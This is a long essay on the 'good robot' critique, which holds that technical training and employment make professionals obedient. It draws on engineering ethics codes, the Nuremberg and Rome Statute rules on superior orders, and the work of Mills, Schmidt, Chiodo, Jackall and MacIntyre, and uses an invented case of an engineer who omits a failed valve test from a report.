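# Following Orders or Using Moral Judgement: The "Good Robot" Critique of Professional Conscience in Technical Work

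## What the "good robot" critique claims and the terms it uses

The "good robot" critique is the claim that professional training and employment turn engineers, scientists and programmers into skilled people who do what an employer assigns without judging whether it is right. It is part of a longer debate in sociology and professional ethics about who is responsible for the harm people do in their jobs. Defenders of professional conscience reply that ethics in technical work depends on each person's ability to notice wrongdoing and refuse to take part. Defenders of role morality hold that a job can make otherwise wrong acts permissible or even obligatory, and that doing the assigned work within the law is usually the ethical choice.

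In an invented example, an engineer at a company that makes pressure-relief valves has run the same test twelve times. The valve opened as it should in eleven runs and stuck in one. While she is writing the report for the customer, her manager tells her to leave out the failed run because the rig was "probably faulty". Nobody has inspected the rig. The manager may well be right, since test rigs do go wrong, and he is not asking her to make up a number. She deletes the row, and the report shows eleven runs and eleven passes.

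Supporters of the good robot critique are struck by how easily this happened. Years of problem sets and appraisals rewarded the engineer for finishing tasks that other people set. She uses her skill to write a clear report but lets her manager decide whether it should be that clear. On this account, she does so because she was trained to, not out of cowardice or dishonesty.

Conscience is the capacity to judge one's own conduct as right or wrong and to be moved by that judgement. A defender of conscience thinks the engineer had everything she needed to act on hers, because she saw the valve stick, she knows the customer will take eleven out of eleven for the whole record, and she could have said no. Openly declining because she judged the omission wrong would have been conscientious refusal. If the manager had sent the report anyway, she could have turned to whistleblowing, which means reporting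 wrongdoing in one's organisation to someone able to act on it, over or outside the normal chain of command.

A defender of role morality starts from the manager's position. Somebody has to decide which runs count, and the company gave the manager that job. He may also know the rig's history. An engineer who overrides every decision she doubts substitutes her own opinion, which can also be wrong, for the judgement of a system that often has more information than she does. The defender need not excuse illegal conduct, such as a report that the engineer knew to be fraudulent. Whether this report is fraudulent depends on facts that the word "probably" leaves open.

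These positions are less opposed than they look. The critique is mainly a claim about what schooling and salaries do to people, while the other two are claims about what an engineer ought to do. A critic can therefore agree that she ought to refuse, but add that her training has made refusal unlikely. A defender of roles can accept the critic's description and approve of what it describes, arguing that the public wants reliable execution from engineers. The critic and the defender of conscience disagree about how much judgement survives the training and whether anyone can rely on it.

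### What "following orders" can mean

All sides use the phrase "following orders", which covers at least four situations. The simplest is obeying an explicit command. The manager tells the engineer to leave the run out, and she does, knowing that this was an instruction and that she could have refused. *Guidance orders coercive orders* (Vallini, 2026), a chapter on international criminal law, distinguishes "guidance" orders from "coercive" ones, and the manager's remark has elements of both. His comment about the rig gives her a reason to think the omission is correct, and his control over her next appraisal gives her a reason to comply whether or not it is.

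Suppose instead that a rule in the company's test manual requires staff to drop any run with a suspected rig fault. Now she is applying a procedure. Nobody gives an order that day, and whoever wrote the rule may have left the company years ago without ever thinking about valves.

Or there is no rule, and she is meeting the expectations of her role. She knows what a customer test report normally looks like, who is waiting for it, and that people in her position do not send out reports with unresolved issues.

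In the remaining variant, nobody is pressing her. She thinks the test rig caused the failed run and removes the run from the data herself. She has adopted her employer's goals and wants the valve to ship as much as her manager does, and this influences how she reads the data.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would have to change for the engineer to report the run. The engineer under command would have reported it if the manager had said nothing. The engineer applying the procedure would report it if the manual changed, and the engineer filling a role would report it if the customer asked to see every anomaly. The engineer who has absorbed the company's goals would have to change her mind about what matters.

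The engineer who acts in her employer's favour without being told to gives the critics their best case. Obedience to explicit commands needs no theory of professional training to explain it, since clerks and conscripts obey them too. But managers of skilled staff often do not know the work in enough detail to command most of what they need, so they depend on people who will make hundreds of small choices in the employer's favour without prompting. The physicist Jeff Schmidt describes the resulting professional as an "obedient thinker", someone free to be inventive at work because the inventions will stay within an outlook that the employer has supplied. In *Disciplined Minds*, his book on salaried professionals, he calls the habit of adopting the outlook of one's superiors at work "ideological discipline". Where that habit has taken hold, the engineer's conscience has no occasion to act,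 because nobody proposes a wrong that she would have to accept or refuse.

This version of the critique is also the hardest to check, because an engineer who has absorbed the company's goals will write the same report as one who soberly concluded that the rig was broken. If critics count every agreement between a worker and an employer as a sign of discipline, no evidence could count against them. A fair test would check whether the engineer questions good results as well as bad ones. The eleven good runs came off the same rig, so an engineer who really thought it faulty would at least wonder about those too. An engineer who doubts only the failure has been swayed by something besides the evidence.

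The label fits her a little oddly, since a robot in the ordinary sense does need instructions. "Good robot" is a descriptive label with no known coiner. The word "robot" goes back to *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that premiered in Prague on 25 January 1921. *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (The New Atlantis, 2011) recounts that Čapek's robots end by destroying the human race.

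The closest published term to "good robot" is "cheerful robot", which the American sociologist C. Wright Mills used for a person who willingly adapts to an organisation and loses the wish to reason independently. Mills (2000), in *The Sociological Imagination*, first published in 1959, asked whether a man could come to "want to become a cheerful and willing robot". He was writing about all of modern society, leisure as well as work, and technical staff were only one example. He noted that people of supreme technical intelligence may do their assigned work efficiently without knowing that it will end in the first atom bomb. The valve engineer, by contrast, knows exactly what she left out.

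### Two duties in one code

Engineering societies' codes of ethics both require loyalty to employers and limit it. The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States begins with a public-safety duty, which requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Its fourth canon sets out the faithful-agent duty, which requires them to act for each employer or client "as faithful agents or trustees". ASABE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers*, which covers agricultural and biological engineers, contains both duties.

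The word "paramount" ranks public safety above loyalty. The two duties still conflict in practice because the safety duty takes priority only where there is a danger, and people often dispute whether there is one. A manager who says the rig was probably faulty is in effect denying that safety is at stake, which leaves only loyalty. If the engineer disagrees and he overrules her in circumstances that endanger life or property, the NSPE code requires her to notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". She has to judge both how real the danger is and which authority is appropriate. Another rule forbids her to reveal facts without the employer's consent unless the law or the code authorises it, so her permission to speak depends on the same judgement. She breaks a confidence if she speaks and is wrong about the danger, but the valve may stick in somebody's boiler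 room while she waits to be certain.

The omitted run is an easier case. Several of the code's rules on honesty apply whether or not anyone is in danger. Engineers must put "all relevant and pertinent information" in their reports and must avoid statements "omitting a material fact". One failure in twelve is relevant to anybody buying the valve. The manager would have a stronger defence if an inspection had shown that the rig was broken, because the run would then reveal nothing about the valve and leaving it out might omit nothing material. But nobody has inspected the rig. Reporting all twelve runs and adding a sentence about the rig would be honest and take little effort.

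It is also not obvious that loyalty favours the manager. The engineer owes the faithful-agent duty to the employer or client, and the manager is neither. The code requires engineers to tell employers when they believe a project will not succeed, so being frank is part of serving the employer. A company that ships a valve based on eleven runs may end up much worse off than one that takes a day to check the rig.

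Two provisions near the end of the code address the excuse of following orders. Engineers accept personal responsibility for their professional activities, and they may not use their association with a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts. But no code can provide an income. In Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader described how conscientious engineers "strive to balance professional ethics with occupational survival". Many of them are probably weighing ethics against their salary, and presenting their concern for the salary as a duty to be a faithful agent.

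### The law on superior orders

"I was only following orders" got its bad name from the trials of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. The tribunal's charter had ruled out orders as a defence and let them count only towards a lighter sentence. The judges kept that rule but wrote that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible", whatever orders there had been. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, set out the principles behind the charter and judgment in its *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles*. Under Principle IV, acting on the order of a government or a superior does not relieve a person of responsibility under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

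The principle does not define "moral choice". When the International Law Commission debated the text on 15 June 1950, one member, Brierly, said that no country's law recognised superior orders as a defence to a crime. Another, el-Khoury, explained that under his country's law, which drew on Islamic law, an order did not by itself free the subordinate from responsibility, though an order from a chief with power to enforce it might. If compulsion is the test, a soldier who would have been shot for refusing may have had no moral choice, but an engineer who risks a poor appraisal plainly has one.

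Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, contains a more detailed rule, which *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* prints in full. Orders again do not excuse a crime, unless three conditions are all met: the person was legally obliged to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the exception matters mainly for war crimes. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a German foreign ministry lawyer writing in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, describes the rule as a compromise between states that wanted no such defence and others, chiefly the United States, that did not want soldiers caught between a duty to obey and a duty to refuse when an order's legality was hard to assess.

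The court's judges first dealt with the defence on page 815 of the 822-page judgment in Al Hassan, a case about the armed group Ansar Dine's rule of Timbuktu. They found that the defence lawyers had done nothing to support the claim, but still held that Article 33 protects only people who commit a crime, not those who assist or contribute to one. This would matter a good deal to technical staff, who are far more likely to assist in a crime than to commit one. Langmack thinks the reading is mistaken. He finds no sign in the drafting history that such a limit was intended, and he argues that a person ordered to provide support from a distant command centre may find it harder to recognise the crime. The judges did not need to settle the point to decide the case, so it is a weaker guide to later cases.

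Vallini argues that orders never justify a crime and can at most, in narrow circumstances, excuse the person who obeyed. Justifying an act means showing that it was permissible, while excusing a person means accepting that the act was wrong but not blaming them for it. Defenders of role morality offer a justification, since they claim that the job makes the act permissible. The law of superior orders doesn't support that claim, but this does little to weaken their position, because they don't defend illegal acts anyway.

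Few technical employees could meet even the first condition of Article 33, a legal obligation to obey. A column in CODE Magazine, a periodical for software developers, describes the argument that programmers must build what their employers tell them to build, and that they bear no responsibility for its effects because they do "work for hire" and earn no royalties. The columnist answers that a programmer outside the armed forces breaks no law by refusing. Programmers who refuse may lose their jobs, which is a real loss, but the law does not require them to obey.

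Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, puts the same question to his students. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), he separates criminal, civil and moral accountability and asks which of them an order from a boss could remove. One of his cases concerns James Mitchell and John Jessen, psychologists who designed interrogation methods for the CIA. In 2015 the American Civil Liberties Union sued them on behalf of two former prisoners and the estate of a third, who died in custody. Mitchell and Jessen had not themselves interrogated the two survivors. A judge let the case go to trial, and in August 2017 the parties settled for an undisclosed sum. The CIA had already agreed to cover the psychologists' liability. No court decided whether they had aided torture, so the case shows that victims can take designers to court but leaves open whether they would win.

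If the valve engineer's report misleads a customer, the ordinary law on fraud and product liability will apply, and she will not face an international tribunal. She might offer the same form of excuse as the Nuremberg defendants, that she was following orders, but she can use it only if there was an order, not if she decided for herself that the rig must have been at fault.

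## How professional training is said to teach obedience

Three writers supply most of the argument that technical training makes people obedient. C. Wright Mills wrote about modern society as a whole in 1959, Jeff Schmidt about American graduate schools in 2000, and Maurice Chiodo about mathematics degrees in lecture notes he released in October 2026. They agree that this obedience comes from more than fear of the boss, but disagree about how it develops and whether the people it shapes are happy.

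### Mills and the cheerful robot

Mills started from a belief that he thought liberals and Marxists had both inherited from the Enlightenment, that people become freer as they organise their affairs more rationally. He thought large organisations had broken that connection. A company or an army can be rational in that each rule and job helps produce a result efficiently, while the people inside it lose the occasion to ask whether the result is worth having. Mills called this "rationality without reason". He illustrated it with an example from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, in which a soldier accurately carries out a long series of sensible actions without knowing their ultimate purpose. In Mills's account, only a few people in commanding positions can see how the parts fit together, and he suspected that some of them only pretended to.

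People come to accept this in stages. Someone with a narrow job sees only a narrow part of the world. Those in power often feel no need to announce or justify what they want, so a worker who senses that something is wrong has no clear target for his objection. He does the best he can and lowers his ambitions to fit his situation. After a while he stops looking for a way out and spends his free time buying things and having fun. He loses the chance to reason independently, then the ability and the wish to do so. Mannheim called the end of this process "self-rationalisation", meaning that a person manages his own impulses, hopes and ways of thinking by the organisation's rules.

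Mills thought people feel troubled when they sense a threat to something they value. The cheerful robot no longer recognizes reason and freedom as values, so he stays cheerful when he loses them, though in Mills's account he still feels a vague unease about nothing in particular. Mills did not claim to know whether this type of person would become dominant, but he rejected the comforting reply that everybody has a natural urge for freedom that will save them in the end.

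Mills had already argued in *White Collar* (1951) that schools played a part in this. According to Elwell's *The Sociology of C. Wright Mills*, he thought that American schools had once tried to produce good citizens but now tried to produce successful specialists, and that colleges taught the values and manners of large organisations along with vocational skills. Mills also distinguished authority, where workers know they are being given orders, from manipulation, where they mistake the manager's aims for their own motives. The valve engineer who removes the failed run unasked could be an example of manipulation.

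This is an interpretation of a whole society, and Mills offered no measurements to support it. It also combines two conditions that can occur separately. The soldier doesn't know what his work is for, while the cheerful robot no longer wants to ask. Telling people the purpose of their work may cure ignorance, and a physicist who learned that he was helping to build a bomb might well object, but it would do nothing for people who have stopped wanting to know. The good robot critique depends on the claim that training produces this unwillingness, and Mills said little about how a course of study could do so.

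### Schmidt on graduate school

Schmidt, who has a doctorate in physics from the University of California, Irvine, gives a much more specific account. He uses "professionals" to mean people whose jobs require advanced credentials, including engineers, scientists, teachers and doctors, but not the senior executives who hire and fire them. About eight in nine of these professionals are salaried employees by Schmidt's count, according to education scholar Andi O'Conor's review of *Disciplined Minds* in Education Review.

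Schmidt begins by claiming that professionals think less independently than workers without their schooling. As Martin (2001) explains in *Review of Jeff Schmidt's Disciplined Minds*, he cites opinion polls from the Vietnam War, in which people with more higher education were more likely to support the war. Schmidt accepts that professionals often hold progressive views about distant matters but argues that they are cautious about matters close to their own work. Few doctors, for instance, campaign to let experienced nurses practise medicine. The polls are weaker evidence than he needs, because supporting the war shows a lack of independence only if independent thinkers would have opposed it.

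Schmidt then asks what employers get for a professional's salary. He points out that a television could deliver a school's official curriculum, yet schools hire teachers, partly because pupils raise things the curriculum doesn't cover and somebody has to respond in its spirit. Employers trust professionals "to extrapolate to new situations" the outlook built into the official material. An employer who could write down every step of a job could hire someone cheaper and hand over the manual, but no manual settles how many tests are enough or how to word a warning. Ideological discipline makes it safe for employers to leave such decisions to professionals. The obedience Schmidt describes therefore lies in how professionals use their judgement, and people who pride themselves on never needing instructions can be very good at it.

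Schmidt supports the claim that outlook matters more than technical knowledge with cases of doctors and other professionals with fake credentials who, he says, got by perfectly well because they had the right attitudes. These cases show that colleagues are poor at spotting missing qualifications. But an impostor who lasts for years may have picked up the skills on the job, and nobody knows how many impostors lacked the skills and failed early.

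The training depends on what Schmidt calls "assignable curiosity", the readiness to be interested in whatever problem one is given. Good students throw themselves into whatever essay subject a teacher sets. The best go beyond what the teacher asked, in ways that will please the teacher, and it does not occur to them to write about something else. Schmidt finds the same habit in researchers who apply for military money. They work out what the funder would find useful, propose it, and still believe that they chose the topic. *A Review of Jeff Schmidt's Disciplined Minds* (Stern, 2001) compares this to a plant bending towards sunlight. Assignable curiosity has a good side, since patients want a doctor who takes an interest in their particular complaint, but Schmidt objects to people who have no other kind of curiosity.

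Schmidt's main example is the qualifying exam in physics, which doctoral students must pass before starting their own research. In a second review under the same title, for the journal Workplace, Martin lists what Schmidt thinks students learn from preparing for it. They memorise tricks that are useful only on exam problems, practise on "problem fragments" cut off from any whole piece of work, and put theory ahead of experiment. Schmidt thinks each of these habits prepares them for a job in which somebody else is in charge of the whole problem and gives them part of it. The time limit also penalises anyone who stops to wonder about the question.

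O'Conor retells Schmidt's story of a student who prepared by reading physics books instead of old exam papers and looked for unusual ways to solve standard problems. He failed the exam, could no longer register for classes and lost his job as a teaching assistant. A tenured professor told Schmidt that a physicist needs "discipline in work and tenacity to stick to problems", and Schmidt takes this as an admission of what the exam is for. The story doesn't establish why the student failed, and he may simply have been too slow at problems a physicist ought to be able to do.

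Students who don't fit often leave without a confrontation. An adviser tells such a student that she will have to work harder on the standard theory, and she "decides for herself" that the career isn't for her. Schmidt calls this "cooling-out work". He thinks it works because everyone regards the exam as neutral, so the people the exam turns away blame themselves.

Schmidt argues that professional training produces compliant employees in two ways, which call for different evidence. It changes people, so that an independent student becomes a compliant one, and it filters them, so that independent students leave and those who remain were compliant from the start. Employers end up with the same staff either way. But if the effect is mostly filtering, a degree teaches little obedience, and the valve engineer would probably have been willing to delete the failed run at eighteen. Nearly half of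 Schmidt's book is about filtering.

His professionals are also much less cheerful than Mills's robot. He describes burnout, overwork and depression, and traces them to the ideals that students gave up during their training. They remember those ideals and ask for money and status in compensation. If he is right, the training does not fully teach obedience, because part of them still objects.

Several reviewers liked the book but doubted its evidence. O'Conor complains that Schmidt never explains how he collected his interviews with students and that he generalises from physics. He also complains that Schmidt leaves out working professionals who resist, which makes all professionals look like "hapless cogs". Martin adds that the account is mainly American, and that an exam can look egalitarian in European countries where patronage decides more careers.

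Stern, a historian, has the most searching objections. He has seen some professors exploit and shame graduate students and others give them almost unlimited freedom, and Schmidt provides no figures on which is more common. He adds that many people take professional degrees part-time while working, and that they knowingly trade some freedom for a better salary rather than absorbing an employer's outlook without noticing. Even so, Stern thinks the book is partly right. In the 1970s he shared a house with two physics students. The more creative of the two failed to fit in and left with a master's degree. The other swore he would never do military work, finished his doctorate on lasers, and went on to build and test them for the military.

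### The firing at Physics Today

Schmidt wrote the book while he was an editor at Physics Today, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, where he had worked for 19 years. It opens with the words "This book is stolen. Written in part on stolen time, that is," an admission, or a boast, that he had worked on it at the office. According to Schmidt, as reported in Sharlet (2000), *Physics Today Fires Author of Book on 'Soul-Battering System' of the Workplace*, the trouble began when his boss came past as a colleague was laughing aloud at a press item about the book. The Adjunct Advocate's *Disciplined Minds Author Seeks Reinstatement* reports that in May 2000, within days of reading the opening, executives walked him to the personnel office, had someone collect his belongings and told him never to return.

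The institute's head, Marc Brodsky, maintained that Schmidt had lost his job for claiming to use working time on something else, and that the subject of the book had nothing to do with it. Maryland's labour department did not accept that this was misconduct. By Schmidt's account, the examiner found that his work on the book did not reach even the lowest of three grades of misconduct. She awarded him full unemployment benefits, and the magazine did not appeal. Gwynne's *Magazine firing backfires* (2001) reported that almost 600 American physicists signed an open letter asking the magazine to take him back. Schmidt later sued, and the institute settled and reinstated him. He resigned a few hours later.

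Schmidt's firing is better evidence of ordinary pressure from an employer than of his book's thesis. *Protests Force Physics Today to Reveal Its Unsound Case* (Rahman, Reiter, Lee and Rancourt, 2002), by four physicists who protested, quotes the findings of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workplace organising. The board's investigators found evidence that Schmidt had organised his colleagues for over a decade, that managers resented it, and that they had threatened staff with discipline to stop them from discussing working conditions. The board still took no action, because it concluded that the law allows a private employer to fire someone over a book. People who keep quiet under such threats understand the risk, and they may not share their managers' outlook at all. This pressure comes from employment, not schooling, and the sociologist Robert Jackall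 and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre have written about it.

The protest also poses a difficulty for Schmidt's argument. Hundreds of people who had been through the physics training he describes as crushing took a public stand on an issue inside their own profession, where he says professionals are most timid. They had little to lose, as most of them worked elsewhere, and the sixteen former members of the magazine's staff who also wrote to protest no longer had jobs there.

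### Five thousand exercises

Chiodo asks his Cambridge students to count the exercises they have attempted. A one-term mathematics module might contain 100, including exam questions, and students take eight to ten modules a year, so they attempt about 1,000 exercises a year. Three years of study and a master's year come to 4,000. The last two years of school add perhaps 1,000 more, for a total of around 5,000 by the end of the master's. Chiodo's argument does not depend on a hostile employer or a biased examiner.

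He thinks the form of these exercises unintentionally teaches obedience. Each exercise leaves out the background and gives exactly the facts needed to solve it, whereas real problems usually come with too much information or too little. A student who has found *x* 5,000 times without asking why anyone wants it may pick up, in his words, "some subconscious degree of intellectual subservience". She may go on solving whatever employers give her because she never learned to say no. One of his examples is a mathematician who modelled the spread of COVID-19 in care homes on the assumption that the residents were shielded. When a journalist asked why he thought they were, the mathematician replied that it was a good question and that "We never checked".

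Chiodo also argues that four strengths that make people good at abstract mathematics can each become an ethical weakness. Precision can turn into inflexibility, as with the mathematician who answers "Do you know the time?" with "Yes". Focused, undisturbed thought can make people slow to adapt when the situation changes. Skill at picking out relevant information can become a habit of blocking out things that matter. Going very deep into one question can make people lose sight of everything else. He imagines someone who, asked to water the flowers, installs a thorough irrigation system during a drought.

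Most of this describes tunnel vision rather than obedience. The man with the irrigation system has not noticed the drought, and he might stop at once if someone pointed it out. Chiodo comes close to Schmidt only on the habit of accepting a problem as given, and the two explain that habit differently. Schmidt thinks graduate schools serve employers. Chiodo thinks many lecturers design their courses for the few students who will one day replace them, and give little thought to the rest. He cites a 2010 Royal Society study of British doctoral graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 53 per cent of whom left academia as soon as they finished.

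The figure of 5,000 measures how much practice students get, not how it affects them. Chiodo offers it as a first approximation, and he bases his claim that repetition leads to subservience on his own observation and on similar arguments by other writers about mathematics education. The same exercises also give students practice in checking their answers, and the validity of a proof doesn't depend on the professor's rank. Surveys that follow students through their degrees test the claim more directly.

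His own experience suggests that the exercises' effect, whatever it is, is easily disrupted. After a lecture on the day of a careers fair in October 2015, he told his students they were free to go, then spoke for nine minutes about who might end up using their skills. Nobody left, and the students applauded. Some told other lecturers about his "25 minute talk". The course that grew out of it is optional, has no exam and runs mainly under the auspices of a student society. Those who attend are presumably the most receptive, but the students who heard the first talk had come for a lecture on the theory of computation.

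### The archers at Agincourt

Chiodo uses the English longbowmen to show what skill without a code of conduct can lead to. From 1363 English law required able-bodied men to practise archery on feast days and banned various other games. Years of drawing heavy bows enlarged their shoulders and twisted their spines. At Agincourt, on 25 October 1415, Henry V defeated some 25,000 French with about 5,000 archers and 900 men-at-arms, the armoured soldiers who included his knights. Fearing that his many prisoners would pick up weapons from the field, he then ordered his men to kill them. The knights balked because, under their code, captors kept prisoners alive and ransomed them. The archers had no such code and carried out the order.

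Chiodo thinks archers resemble mathematicians. Both start young, often because the state requires it, and train largely alone. Both work far from the people they affect and have no shared rules about how to treat them.

The parallel holds best on the last point. Two groups of soldiers received the same order from the same king, and the group with an established rule against it refused. The parallel is much weaker on distance. An archer may well feel detached from a target 300 metres away, but the prisoners were not far away when he killed them. The two groups also differed in more than training. Chiodo mentions that the archers came from a lower social class, which presumably made a royal order harder to resist. The knights' code was also profitable, because a dead prisoner brings no ransom, so they may have refused for money as well as honour.

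The knights had also trained for years, and their refusal followed a rule they had learned along with their weapons. The story suggests that people who learn a skill together with a rule about its use are more likely to refuse, and it gives little support to the idea that long technical training dulls the conscience. Chiodo wants mathematics departments to teach roughly this combination of skill and rule. Mills thought that such rules could begin with individuals. In a passage from *The Causes of World War III* (1958), reprinted in *C. Wright Mills On*, he wrote that a scientist who refuses begins "the practice of a professional code".

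### What else training gives people

The plainest objection to all three writers is that training supplies the knowledge people need to object. The engineer knows from her degree whether a valve that sticks once in twelve runs is alarming, and a passer-by would not. Schmidt and Martin both have doctorates in physics, and Chiodo has two in mathematics, so the critique comes largely from people who went through the process it condemns. A reviewer for the American Physical Society's Forum on Physics and Society observed that the title of *Disciplined Minds* has two meanings. Graduate school may make a mind more focused or discipline it into obeying a hierarchy, and a good course could easily do both.

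Supporters of the critique can reply that training teaches people to find faults but makes them less inclined to raise them. This reply is coherent, but it narrows the critique. It implies that trained people remain fully able to judge and are only somewhat less likely to do so unprompted, which is a much weaker claim than that training turns them into instruments.

The other objection is that Schmidt treats a professional who shares her superiors' outlook as disciplined, when that outlook may be right. If a senior engineer and a junior one agree that a safety valve needs more than three test runs, the most likely explanation is that it does. Teachers pass on true beliefs along with convenient ones, and a student who gives the "best" answer on a standardised test may have sensed the examiner's values or may just know the subject. Schmidt's defence is that he means political outlook, such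 as whose interests the work should serve, not technical competence. This helps, but it leaves open who decides which outlooks are independent. Stern complains that Schmidt seems to count only people who accept his own radical politics as free. Asking whether an engineer doubts good results as readily as bad ones avoids that difficulty, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

On the critique's reading, the valve engineer treats the failed run as she learned to treat a surplus figure in an exercise. For years, whoever set the problem also decided what belonged in it, and she became good at finding the relevant data and ignoring the rest. Now her manager decides what belongs, and when he says "probably faulty", she understands that the run doesn't count. Schmidt would add that the manager hardly needed to speak, since she already knew what the company wanted the report to show,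 and Mills would expect her not to be troubled afterward.

Her degree almost certainly included laboratory classes in which students lost marks for leaving out a bad result without giving a reason, which is awkward for this reading. A supporter of the critique can answer that she learned this rule, like everything else, as a requirement of whoever was marking her work, and that her manager now sets the requirements. If so, she would report the failed run just as readily under a manager who wanted to see it.

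## How employment is said to narrow moral judgement

The valve engineer spent a few years on her degree but may work for forty. Even if Schmidt and Chiodo are wrong about exams and exercises, a critic could still argue that jobs teach people whose judgement counts. The best-known evidence for this comes from Robert Jackall, an American sociologist who did fieldwork among corporate managers in the 1980s to learn how bureaucracy shapes their sense of right and wrong.

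### What Jackall found among managers

*Moral Mazes* (Jackall, 1988) quotes a former vice-president who thought that what was right in a corporation, unlike at home or in church, was "what the guy above you wants from you". *Moral Mazes Redux* (Jackall, 2009) describes the fieldwork behind the book, in which Jackall looked for managers' "moral rules-in-use", the rules they follow in practice, whatever the company's code of ethics says. He worked mainly in a large chemical company, a textile company and a public relations firm. He also gathered material in 36 other corporations that ended up refusing him full access, and studied 18 whistleblowers in 13 organisations.

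Jackall argues that managers learn to narrow their moral judgement informally. Success in a large organisation depends less on the work than on how superiors and colleagues interpret it, so managers watch both groups closely for cues. Those who rise make others feel "morally comfortable" when the facts are murky. They adjust their clothes and vocabulary, then their habits of mind, and leave the morality of home and church outside work. Jackall calls this self-rationalisation, a term from Mannheim that Mills had also used. But the managers he met were far more alert than Mills's cheerful robot. In a European Management Journal interview (Laroche and Jackall, 2006), he called self-rationalisation "an entirely voluntary process" that people go through because they want the rewards.

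Superiors tend to take credit for their subordinates' work, while few companies track who made which mistake. An ambitious manager can therefore move on before his mistakes come to light and leave a successor to answer for them. Superiors also leave the details to their subordinates. Jackall describes a boss who asks for a subordinate's best thinking on a problem and replies "I think you can do better than that" until the subordinate reaches the answer the boss wanted all along. The boss never learns exactly what consequences the answer will have, which spares him "guilty knowledge". The subordinate who worked it out has that knowledge and may also get the blame.

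In one of the book's examples, a manufacturing process failed at a cost of about $50 million, and Jackall watched a "circle of blame" form. The researchers insisted that the process had worked on an experimental scale and that the engineers had put it into practice badly, while the engineers said that the research had been ill-conceived. In another example, an accountant named Brady found that his chief executive was manipulating the figures. When Jackall described the case to other managers, they saw no ethical question in it. They thought Brady's mistake was to go around his boss. They pointed out that plenty of other executives had known and done nothing, that he could have resigned, and that nothing he did would have made much difference anyway.

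The blogger Sarah Constantin reasonably suggests in *Book Recommendations* (2019) that Jackall may have picked the most damning quotations, and that the most cynical managers may have been the readiest to talk. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to engineers. Jackall did his main fieldwork among managers, though he thought that people in science and medicine would recognise the managers' experience. An engineer who doesn't want to become a manager has less reason to remake herself, and Jackall accepted that some people settle for a fixed position that doesn't demand it.

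### The case of J

Jackall's managers know they are adapting, whereas the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre was interested in whether people who don't know can still be at fault. In *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, MacIntyre (1999) imagines a man called J, who "might be anybody". J's teachers taught him that a good person carries out his assigned duties and keeps out of other people's business. He became a father, the treasurer of his sports club and, in wartime, a non-commissioned officer. He then made his career on the railways, rising to schedule passenger and freight trains. Early on he was mildly curious about whether his trains carried commuters or holidaymakers, pig iron or cattle, but his superiors firmly told him to attend to his own job, and he got into the habit of not asking. He kept the habit when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews on their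 way to extermination camps. When questioned about it later, he answered, "I did not know. It was not for someone in my position to know." MacIntyre assumes that he was telling the truth.

J's defence has some basis, because some roles require people to ignore things. An examiner should give the prize to the candidate with the highest marks, even if she can see that he is arrogant and that winning will make him worse. But a clerk in a lost property office should not return a handgun to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid, although returning things is his job. MacIntyre thinks moral agents must be able to tell such cases apart. J never tried to, because he thought the rules of his role were the only rules.

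MacIntyre thinks modern working life can produce people like J without anyone ordering them to stop asking. He calls the cause compartmentalisation, which means living by separate standards in separate roles, so that nobody judges any role from outside. In the 1970s he took a small part in a study of decision-making in the American electric power industry. Executives answered much the same questions differently as executives, as parents and as concerned citizens, and they seemed unaware of it. They could seriously consider reducing total power consumption as citizens but not as executives.

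Two things keep the compartments apart. In each one, people have a standard way of dealing with considerations from outside it. If an executive proposed selling less electricity, his colleagues would treat him as a joke, and if he persisted, as "background noise". People also have nowhere to discuss with others how the standards of their various roles compare and then act on what they conclude. They meet one set of people at work and another at home, and hardly anyone sees them in all their roles.

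MacIntyre's example from research closely resembles the valve report. A chief executive exaggerates a project's progress to keep customers and support the share price. His scientists must not lie to him or contradict him in public. They can object only by arguing that the deception will eventually cost the company money. When the same scientists publish in a journal, no outside purpose excuses deception, and their colleagues will expose and expel anyone who falsifies data. MacIntyre thinks that people who move between the two settings often exchange one "ethics of deception" for the other without noticing.

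MacIntyre argues that none of this excuses J, or anyone else whose life is divided into compartments. Moving smoothly from one role to the next is a skill that belongs to the person, not to any of the roles. Even a ticket-seller, unlike a ticket machine, has to choose how to do the job, and anyone who asks how best to do a job will eventually face questions that cannot be answered from within it. To stop thinking at that point every time takes "a peculiar kind of self-discipline". Other people may supply the motive, but nobody can form the habit without cooperating. MacIntyre therefore calls such people co-authors of their own condition and thinks they are responsible for their ignorance. J has even less of an excuse because he had chosen his way of life, as shown by his ability to examine it and proudly defend it as the best one. MacIntyre rejects the common view that J must have known,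 because it implies that he would be innocent if he had not.

MacIntyre's argument is weakest on how J came to stop asking what was in the wagons. J did ask, and people with power over him told him not to. Calling what followed a refusal makes it sound more deliberate than learning a job usually is. MacIntyre also holds that people can only test their moral judgements in the company of others, and J had no such company. But J had wondered about the wagons and gave up the question, so he deserves some blame, though perhaps not as much as MacIntyre assigns.

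The practical part of the lecture describes the kind of relationships J lacked. MacIntyre says that to act as a moral agent, a person must see herself as more than the sum of her roles. She must have good reason to trust her own judgement, which requires putting it to people who will criticise it. She must also answer to some of those people for how she lives as well as how she performs her roles. Certain families, workplaces, schools, churches and local communities make this possible, as long as they discuss everyday decisions and not just general principles. Their members can develop integrity, which MacIntyre defines as being the same person in every setting, and constancy, which is pursuing the same goods over a long time. They will also come into conflict with their employers, because they have learned to ask what their society "needs you and others not to know".

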